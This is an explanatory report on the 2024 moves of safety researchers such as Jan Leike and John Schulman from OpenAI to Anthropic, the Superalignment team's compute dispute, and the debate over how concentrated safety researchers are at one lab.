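# The 2024 moves of safety researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic and the worry about concentration at one lab

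## The 2024 moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and how they were read

In 2024 two senior researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, left OpenAI for Anthropic. Both had led work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and follow the limits its developers intend. Leike left in May, in open disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, and the company broke up the team he had co-led. Schulman left on friendly terms in August, then quit Anthropic about six months later. Several other safety researchers, whose main work is preventing serious harm from AI systems, also left OpenAI that year. The moves later contributed to a debate about whether too much of the field now works for one company.

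OpenAI and Anthropic are both frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop what Quartz described as safer chatbots. Its models are called Claude. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's head of safety, and Anthropic grew out of a group that objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became a partner in 2019.

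### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Leike, who was already head of alignment. Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This only works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever did not expect people to be able to do this for systems much smarter than themselves, and thought such systems could arrive within the decade.

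Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to do the rest of the work. Before trusting it, they would use automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught the worst cases. They gave themselves four years. They promised to share the results widely and considered helping with the safety of other companies' models part of the job.

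OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point, spread over the four years. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) later spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got anything close to that. The team drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed each quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, the company's leadership routinely refused. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

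The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of it in the fourth. The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That matches the first three years of the last interpretation, so the figures alone can't show that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. But OpenAI then dissolved the team, so there was no team left to receive the rest.

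### May 2024

The team's position had weakened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. Staff rebelled, Altman came back within days, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part and left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never returned to work and no longer directed the team, which left it without anyone influential enough to argue for its compute. Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse from then on, and one said it had been a problem from the start.

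On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving the company. Leike followed within hours with a post on X that read "I resigned", as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024). (Kahn puts Leike's resignation on the Friday of that week, but Hetzner's report had come out on the Wednesday.)

Leike gave his reasons on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) drew on that line for their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Longer extracts appear in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a May 2024 thread on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. In them, Leike said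 he wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute in the preceding months. Kahn's sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their equity, supported his claim about compute.

The same day, news came out that OpenAI had told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other teams. OpenAI described this as integrating the work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024).

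Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on Saturday 18 May. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, then described an approach that put much more weight on testing the models under development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. The LessWrong post said the reply didn't really say anything, which seems too harsh. Leike wanted more work on systems that did not exist yet, and Altman and Brockman were politely telling him that they disagreed about priorities.

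On 28 May OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee, with Altman as a member. On the same day Leike, who had been out of a job for two weeks, announced that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission".

### What Leike went to Anthropic to do

Leike named three lines of research for his new team.

- Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work too difficult or too plentiful for them to check unaided. One example is to have a second AI system point out the mistakes in a long piece of code, so that the human reviewer knows where to look.
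- Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and testing whether it does better than the supervisor. The weak supervisor stands in for people and the strong model for some future system that outstrips them. If the strong model just copies its supervisor's errors, that bodes badly for human supervision of such systems.
- Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do alignment research.

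Leike seems to have taken his research programme from OpenAI to Anthropic largely intact. Automated research had been the central goal of the 2023 plan, and the other two topics in his announcement were OpenAI's proposed way of training the automated researcher. The Superalignment team had also published experiments on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. Leike's post does not mention other parts of the plan, such as the deliberately misaligned models, but a one-sentence job announcement is weak evidence that he had dropped them. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, thought the new role sounded almost identical to the old one, and Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) also described the topics as similar.

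Leike still appears to be at Anthropic, but his current title is unclear. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described a colleague, Evan Hubinger, as alignment science lead.

### Schulman's two departures

Schulman came to OpenAI from a doctorate at Berkeley when it was founded in 2015, and he played a key part in building ChatGPT. By 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024), he was head of alignment science and co-led the post-training team, which refines new models before they go into products. He also more or less replaced Leike. The LessWrong post reported in May that he would apparently lead the superalignment work, and OpenAI put him on its new safety committee. When he left in August, OpenAI lost its most senior alignment researcher for the second time in three months.

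John Schulman announced the move on 5 August 2024 (6 August in some reports). In a note to colleagues that he posted on X, printed at length in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024), he said he mainly wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He expected to find new perspectives at Anthropic and colleagues deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He also addressed the obvious interpretation, writing, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," and adding that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. In reply, Altman called him a brilliant researcher and a great friend.

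That praise is hard to reconcile with what Kahn's sources had said in May about refused requests for chips. Schulman may have had a better experience in his own teams, support may have improved over the summer, or he may have been gracious to old friends. Readers could also take his wish for deeply engaged colleagues as an indirect comment on OpenAI, which had just lost many of them, though Schulman never said he meant it that way.

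In February 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Schulman had left Anthropic "just five months after signing on". Murati had left OpenAI in September 2024, and her company did not yet have a public name or a clear product direction. Goldman relied on two anonymous sources and could not establish why Schulman had left so soon. The start-up became Thinking Machines Lab. *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, a Built In profile from around the end of 2025, describes Schulman as its chief scientist and says he plans for the company to release its own models in 2026.

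### The other departures

Leike and Schulman were the best-known names on a longer list of departures from OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left before them. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. In May, a reader of the LessWrong thread worked out that four of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had already left.

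The only overall figure from that year comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained that August. Besides Schulman, Goldman named seven others who had left: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Burns was lead author on the weak-to-strong paper.

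This is the estimate of one former employee, who had left four months earlier and was openly critical of the company. Kokotajlo was counting only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models. Some members of the old Superalignment team had also moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Still, the names make a loss of roughly that size believable. OpenAI responded to the article with a general statement of pride in its safety record and did not dispute the number.

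Goldman did not report where these people went, so the fall from 30 to 16 does not mean that 14 people joined Anthropic. Press coverage from that summer gives new employers for only three of the leavers named here: Leike and Schulman, who went to Anthropic, and Sutskever, who went to his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

### How commentators read the moves

Many people took the departures as a judgment on OpenAI. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman posted sarcastically on 15 May about "an exodus of safety researchers", and others repeated the word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, used it five days later in the title of *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), and Fortune used it in two headlines in August. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked whether the public should be worried and whether OpenAI's board would do anything.

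This reading is clearly right for Leike, who gave it himself. LessWrong readers disagreed about how far to take it. One argued that the Superalignment team had been "safety-washing" all along, a show of concern that OpenAI would drop once it slowed progress. Another replied that OpenAI had rival factions, and that the one most concerned with safety had sincerely wanted the team but lost power after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Most of Kahn's sources fit the second account better, since they described a shortage that worsened after November 2023, though one source supported the first by dating the shortage to the team's first days.

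The verdict is harder to extend to the others. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and Schulman praised the company's investment in alignment. One reason to discount praise from people leaving OpenAI in those months is that its exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company and allowed it to take back equity they had already earned. Altman said in May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company promised to fix the paperwork. Criticism could still have cost a leaver money, so Leike's statement deserves more weight. Schulman's praise is weak evidence, but that doesn't make it a hidden complaint, and by August he could have left without mentioning alignment.

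Lazzaro focused on where Leike went. She wrote on 30 May that companies had mostly competed for AI researchers with pay packages, reportedly as high as $10 million, and access to chips. Leike had gone to a rival to do basically the same job, which suggested to her that a company's safety record might start to matter in hiring too. She called Anthropic the main beneficiary so far. Leike's move has held up well as an example, since he seems to have stayed, but Schulman's has not. He left Anthropic after about half a year for a start-up that had announced no safety mission and was run by an executive whom Kahn's sources had linked to the refusals of compute. If a company's attitude to safety explains his move in August, it is hard to see how it also explains the one in February.

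The remaining explanation is that people change jobs. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors*, summed up Schulman's account as "It's not OpenAI — it's him", perhaps sceptically, since she had just listed criticisms of OpenAI's safety practices. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, grouped Schulman's exit with Brockman's sabbatical and the departure of a product executive, as one more sign of a start-up losing its original team, with three of its eleven founders left. He hardly treated it as a safety story. Schulman's later conduct fits this explanation best, since he moved twice in six months and never criticised OpenAI, which he left in August.

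Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

Nobody in this coverage seems to have raised the worry that a large share of the field's safety researchers would be concentrated at one employer. Between May and August 2024, commentators wrote about what OpenAI was losing, and any who considered Anthropic saw it as a competitor benefiting from the losses. Kokotajlo came closest when he warned of groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority there thinks and on people's incentives. He was talking about the researchers who had stayed at OpenAI, and he did not apply the point to Anthropic, which Leike and Schulman had just joined.

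## Arguments for and against gathering safety researchers at one lab

In late 2024, within months of Leike and Schulman joining Anthropic, Mark Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that more safety researchers should consider Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Xu worked on the research agenda of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, so he was not recruiting for either company. His post was a short list of considerations, and the replies contain much of the opposing case.

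### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

Xu thought DeepMind might well build the most capable models, since Google has a lot of talent and owns a lot of computers. If so, the world needs a strong safety team there. Anthropic rents its computers, and Xu could imagine a supplier such as Amazon starting its own competitor and cutting Anthropic off. Safety researchers who had joined Anthropic to influence the most powerful systems would then be at a company that wasn't building them.

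Anthropic has not fallen behind so far. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) complains that the company is pushing the frontier itself. But Xu's argument holds even if DeepMind doesn't win, as long as it is one of the labs that could build something dangerous.

Xu's other main reason was that Anthropic has the stronger safety culture, which makes it a more pleasant place for a safety researcher to work. People may therefore go there even when they would do more good elsewhere. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, from the same thread, proposes moving people between two research topics until one more researcher would reduce the risk by the same amount in either. This rule applies equally well to two employers, and it doesn't take into account how pleasant each is to work for. Xu had also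 heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. DeepMind had just opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so location was no longer a strong reason to overlook it.

One person replied that a pleasant culture might be associated with better research. Strong researchers learn from one another and get better feedback, so each may achieve more in a large group. The same person guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* offers some second-hand support for this. Safety researchers its author knew at DeepMind said they had more trouble getting resources. The dispute over chips at OpenAI suggests that access to computing power matters a good deal, but hearsay from a few people isn't enough to establish how much it differs between labs.

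Xu accepted that DeepMind's bureaucracy might make researchers there less productive, but he did not think most of a safety researcher's impact came from the research itself rather than from their effect on the company. The reply was that a smaller company is easier to influence, so Anthropic could be the better choice for that reason too. This was a reasonable point in 2024, but it has weakened as Anthropic has grown. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) remembers about forty people on two floors in late 2022 and now calls the company a massive organisation with many silos.

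Another reply was gloomier about both companies. Its author thought DeepMind was beyond repair and Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough, but that Anthropic might still become "the one actually good scaling lab" (a scaling lab is a frontier lab). The author found it hard to explain why having one would help. One answer is that a good lab can do things outsiders can't, such as study the most capable models from the inside, publish what it finds, and give governments credible evidence of danger.

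That reply also included a test for Anthropic, which was to explain publicly why the risk of extinction is so hard to remove and, in some circumstances, to campaign for a worldwide halt of twenty years or more. Anthropic has since partly met this test by promising research on how labs could verify a slowdown and saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Akash, who writes about AI policy on LessWrong, called the announcement probably the best that any frontier lab had made about AI risk in recent memory. But Zarkesh points out that Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

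Some people in the thread also defended DeepMind. Several of its staff invited readers to apply. Another commenter thought people underrated the lab, noting that its governance team had published proposals for international coordination while Anthropic had said very little on the subject. The same commenter added that Google has the final say over what DeepMind does.

### An invented example

The last reply is that alignment research helps everyone once it is public, so it hardly matters who paid for it. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this.

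Suppose there are two labs and twenty safety researchers. A lab's chance of a serious failure is 20% with no safety researchers, 10% with ten, and 7% with twenty. The labs' failures are independent, so the chance that neither fails is the product of their chances of avoiding failure.

| Arrangement | Risk at lab A | Risk at lab B | Chance that neither fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten researchers at each lab | 10% | 10% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% |
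| All twenty at lab A | 7% | 20% | 0.93 × 0.80 = 74.4% |
| All twenty at lab A, with lab B using their published methods | 7% | 12% | 0.93 × 0.88 = 81.8% |

In this example, splitting twenty researchers evenly between two labs is safer than putting them all at lab A, because the first ten at a lab reduce risk much more than the next ten. Better teamwork at lab A can't make up the difference. Even if the twenty eliminated lab A's risk, lab B's 20% risk would leave an 80% chance that both labs avoid disaster. Putting them all at lab A is better only if lab B gets enough of the benefit through published research.

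The result therefore depends on how well safety methods transfer to a lab that doesn't employ the people who devised them. Concentration is better if lab B's risk falls below about 12.9%, which means that publications must reduce its risk by roughly 71% as much as ten researchers working there would. The table's assumptions favor concentration, because methods transfer only when all the researchers are at lab A. If the two groups of ten also read each other's papers, and this reduced each lab's risk from 10% to 9.5%, splitting the researchers would again be slightly better.

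Rohin Shah, whose team works on safety at DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the team's bottleneck had shifted from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation. He also said that some outside research had been very useful, especially Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are not aligned. Published research can therefore help other labs, but they need people to put it into practice. The fall to 12% therefore looks optimistic for a lab with no safety staff. DeepMind has plenty, so it could probably absorb Anthropic's methods better than lab B could.

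The example also assumes that the first few researchers at a lab are the most valuable. A commenter called kave questioned this, asking whether safety at a lab is more of an "O-ring" or a "Swiss cheese" process. In a Swiss cheese process, every safeguard has holes, but each added layer catches some of what the others miss, so a lab with few layers gains a lot from one more. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though everything else worked. If safety is like that, ten researchers at a careless lab may achieve almost nothing, and it could be better to have one lab that gets everything right. In the invented example, if ten researchers only reduced a lab's risk to 18%, spreading them would give a 67% chance of no failure, and concentrating them would be safer even with no published methods.

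### The harms that Carlsmith listed

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. His announcement took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and briefly listed ways this could do harm: group-think, less willingness to criticise Anthropic, bad status dynamics, talent that would be more useful elsewhere, and too much exposure to a single point of failure.

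Group-think can develop without a manager enforcing it, because people who work together every day come to share assumptions and hear fewer objections to them. Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, describes how this can happen among people with good intentions. The company justifies building frontier models partly by its distrust of other developers. This gives its staff a motive to think badly of OpenAI, since a kinder view would make their own work harder to defend, which is painful for people who see themselves as altruists. He writes that such biases become "particularly hard to recognize" when everyone around you shares them, and that he saw the full extent of his own only after he had left.

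Zarkesh's testimony is useful, but it is about the company's strategy and its rivals. He did research on training Claude to use computers and then led an infrastructure team, so he is not describing how Anthropic's safety researchers judge one another's methods. Vendrov's account is more relevant to that question. In a junior job there in 2022 and 2023, he doubted that the company's alignment research would work for more powerful systems. His colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts, though he may have lost the arguments because he was wrong. He adds that the leadership was very responsive to criticism, and warns that these are one person's memories, weighted towards emotional moments.

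A change of surroundings can distort a person's views as well as correct them. In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who have assumptions of their own. Akash reported getting better at criticising the labs after spending time in London and Washington, away from the Bay Area, but admitted that someone who started in those cities might have had the same experience in reverse. Carlsmith's precautions were publishing his main views before he joined and staying in touch with people who disagree with him. But it is hard to see how a lab could get much benefit from strong colleagues working closely together without risking group-think.

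People inside and outside Anthropic can be reluctant to criticise it. Employees have salaries, friends and shares to lose. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September 2026 after three years, gave up his equity to leave, according to Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told her that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish on anything else if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure might still affect him.

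People outside the company may avoid criticizing it to protect their job prospects. Akash argued that many people entering AI safety hope to work for a lab one day and correctly expect that a reputation for attacking labs would end their chances. Critics also risked losing money and status, since people close to the labs tended to dismiss the harshest ones as unserious. The person behind AI Lab Watch, a project that rates labs on safety, disagreed in part, having received overwhelmingly positive feedback from senior people in the field. Akash thought that labs could accept detailed ratings more easily than a challenge to their whole strategy. If one employer is the obvious next job for most of the field, fewer people can risk offending it. Zarkesh, Vendrov and Coxon all voiced criticism publicly, but they did so after leaving.

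Carlsmith did not say what he meant by "bad status dynamics". A likely mechanism is that a job at Anthropic becomes the accepted sign of a serious safety researcher. Ambitious people then apply there first, their arrival raises the company's standing further, and equally good work at a non-profit or in government gets less notice. Xu's rumour about people who never considered DeepMind is consistent with this, but good pay and good colleagues could also explain their choice.

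His point about talent that would be more useful elsewhere is Xu's argument again, widened to take in governments and non-profits.

If most safety researchers worked at Anthropic, the field would have a single point of failure. The company could lose its rented computers, as Xu feared, or its leaders could stop supporting safety work, and most of the field's projects would suffer at once. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a small-scale precedent. The usual reply is that researchers can move, as Leike did when he found a new job within two weeks. But other employers would find it much harder to take in most of a field at once, especially if they had never built safety teams of their own.

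A flawed idea shared by both labs could also be the point of failure. The invented example treats the two labs' failures as independent, but if lab B copies lab A's methods, it also copies their flaws. In the third arrangement, the chance that both labs fail is 0.84%. If each lab's risk stayed the same, complete dependence would raise that chance to 7%. It would also raise the chance that neither fails, to 88%, so dependence is mainly a concern for someone who thinks the world could survive one lab's failure but not two.

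### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

Carlsmith thought his particular job at Anthropic, shaping Claude's character and values, was a notably better opportunity for him than he would have elsewhere. He counted working with more people who shared his concerns as a benefit of concentration. Otherwise, he said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the problem of researchers' concentration at one lab.

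He also thought, without great confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier lab can do. He liked the AI industry less when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that a fair version of this thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If the best of them would have built strong safety teams at DeepMind or in government, a world without Anthropic looks better than it does at first.

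He joined but had reservations about the whole enterprise. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and said he would leave if he decided the move was a mistake.

His reasons are good ones for a person with an unusual skill and a job that suits it, but they help less in deciding how many safety researchers should work at Anthropic. Every recruit can say, perhaps correctly, that the role suits them and that one more person hardly changes the total, even as the total keeps growing.

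### Leaving Anthropic, or the labs altogether

The most sweeping call for safety researchers to leave Anthropic is an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*. It repeats familiar complaints that Anthropic is racing ahead without a good plan for safety, gave only lukewarm support to safety legislation in California, and encourages a race with China. It then proposes that worried staff quit and found a safer lab, under a non-profit board with the power to fire the chief executive, and calls this a radical idea that nobody has ever tried. The joke is that Anthropic was itself founded by people who left OpenAI over such worries, and the proposed board resembles OpenAI's. The post implies, fairly, that another breakaway lab would add one more competitor to the race and face the same commercial pressures.

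Mikhail Samin objects specifically to the dozens of people who make Anthropic's models more capable because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, and who would refuse the same job at OpenAI or DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong, but accepts that some people at Anthropic do very useful safety work. His argument gives safety researchers no direct reason to leave. They might still worry that their presence reassures those working on capabilities, since Samin also thinks that Anthropic attracts talent by talking publicly about safety, much as OpenAI once did with its non-profit structure.

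Xu considered the choice between Anthropic and DeepMind less important than the choice between a frontier lab and an outside body, such as a government safety institute, Redwood Research, or METR, which evaluates AI models. He warned that lab work might damage a later career. The public might see former lab staff as "corrupted" after a future AI disaster short of extinction, much as some climate campaigners distrust anyone who worked for an oil company, even to cut its emissions. Someone replied by listing three researchers who had moved from labs to good posts outside: Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, Geoffrey Irving at its British counterpart, and Beth Barnes at METR. Xu answered that he was talking about the future. These careers don't test his prediction, because no such disaster had happened.

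Akash went further, urging people who worked on governance at labs, and many technical researchers, to seriously consider leaving for government, because officials were still unsure what to do about AI and needed people who understood it, while competition limited what anyone inside a lab could achieve. Someone replied with a warning about "evaporative cooling", in which the people most worried about safety leave, those who remain care less, and the lab gets worse. Akash agreed that a mass departure would be harmful but thought too few people were leaving, because labs paid better, moved faster and seemed more exciting than government. After the departures of 2024, Akash saw a stronger case for staying at OpenAI than at Anthropic or DeepMind.

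## How concentrated safety researchers are

Whether too many safety researchers work at Anthropic depends partly on what share of the field's safety researchers work there. The figures people cite most often don't measure that share. Some count the engineers who move to Anthropic from its rivals, and others track how fast the company is growing.

Anthropic could hire eight people from OpenAI for each one it lost to OpenAI and still employ only a small share of safety researchers, if most of them worked at neither company. It could also double its safety teams without raising its share, if the rest of the field doubled too.

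### Moves between the labs

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers using a database of more than 650 million people. It found that in 2023 and 2024, about eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire didn't publish counts, so the number of people who moved could be a few dozen or several hundred.

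SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's new employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind kept its new staff almost as well as Anthropic did, even though movement between the two labs was so one-sided. Anthropic's rate is based on fewer people, since it was founded only in 2021 and the calculation only covers staff who had joined at least two years earlier.

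All of this data comes from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. Some moves may also show up late because DeepMind was reportedly stopping some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The SignalFire (2026) report treats six frontier labs as a single group, so there are no newer rates to compare.

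SignalFire's ratios cover engineers in general and don't separate out those who work on safety. They also exclude people who join Anthropic from outside the labs, such as Carlsmith, who described his move from a non-profit funder in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). If Anthropic hired mainly from universities and non-profits, its share of the field could rise a great deal without changing these ratios.

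### How fast each lab is growing

The growth figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported them in August 2026 in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki counted research scientists, engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers or executives. Like SignalFire, it did not count safety researchers separately.

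| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period for arrivals and departures | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio covers a later period than the others, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so DeepMind has become worse at attracting people, keeping them, or both.

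Fast growth almost automatically gives a company a high ratio of hires to departures, so Anthropic's ratio of 22 does not prove that its staff are extraordinarily loyal. If two companies each start with 1,000 staff and lose 50 in a year, but one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 150, their ratios are 22 and 3, even though their staff were equally likely to leave.

Zeki also found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Many of them did not work on safety, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reasons that current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan for the departures are not specific to safety researchers: cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic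 before they went public.

### Anthropic's share of the field

The highest estimate of Anthropic's share comes from a forum argument in 2026. A commenter wrote that more than half of the "talent-weighted safety people" in effective altruism worked at Anthropic, and put the figure at around 55% when someone doubted this. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The commenter had made spreadsheets over several years and checked the number with others. A simple count of full-time safety staff at each organisation had given an even higher share, which the commenter thought was an overcount.

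A "talent-weighted" estimate gives more weight to people the commenter considers more able. Suppose Anthropic employed ten of the movement's safety people and twenty worked elsewhere. If each of the ten counted as three people and everyone else as one, Anthropic would have a third of the people but 60% of the talent. The commenter did not explain the weights, and two well-informed people could easily choose different ones. The person who doubted the estimate was especially sceptical that it would hold if non-technical talent were included.

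The estimate also leaves out everyone outside effective altruism, including many safety researchers at universities, in government and at the labs. The omission made some sense, because the commenter was arguing that the movement defers too much to Anthropic. But the estimate does not imply that Anthropic employs 55% of the world's safety researchers.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) tried to count the whole field, including universities, non-profits and government institutes. The count came to the equivalent of 604 full-time people working on technical AI safety at 67 organisations.

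| Employer | Technical safety staff | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 7% |
| METR | 31 | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Everyone else | about 310 | 51% |

By this count, Anthropic employs only about one in fifteen of the field's technical researchers, and the British government employs more of them. McAleese also counted roughly 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and campaigning, but did not list Anthropic among their employers, which must be an omission.

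McAleese based the numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the figures for the labs were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had counted only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and accepted that fast-growing labs might have more of them. But a member of a Berkeley research centre said its figure was also too low, with about 18 technical safety staff rather than 10, and that the list missed many Chinese groups. If the count is too low everywhere, correcting it might not change Anthropic's share much.

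There is better evidence that 40 is too low for Anthropic. In 2026 Beth Barnes of METR answered the complaint that her organisation had used up a lot of the field's talent by contrasting it with Anthropic. She named from memory 30 people there with several years' experience of technical safety work. By her account, 21 had been on safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind, and nine had worked full time on safety at universities or non-profits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30, and thought there were probably about 30 more whom she was unsure of or who were less clear examples.

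Barnes's list includes Leike and six of the seven less famous people whom Goldman named in August 2024 as having left OpenAI. Even if both expected errors were among those six, most of the seven would have ended up at Anthropic, which the press coverage that summer didn't establish. The list also includes the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so it shows where experienced people work, not who has moved recently. Some of the 30 may now work on other things. Still, if Barnes could think of 30 experienced people without looking anything up, Anthropic probably had more than 40 safety researchers in total.

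Barnes's exchange with a critic also shows how much these counts depend on definitions. She had said that only two or three of METR's staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. The critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been in the field for years. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, grantmakers or policy people, and that she was counting only full-time technical jobs. She had already corrected an earlier version of her claim that she called an overstatement.

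Someone else agreed with Barnes about METR but thought Anthropic had had a "massive negative" effect on the supply of talent for technical safety work. They thought DeepMind's safety team had probably had a moderate effect, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London. Researchers who continue doing safety work at Anthropic remain in the field, but other employers lose them, so Anthropic's effect may well feel that negative to anyone trying to hire an experienced researcher.

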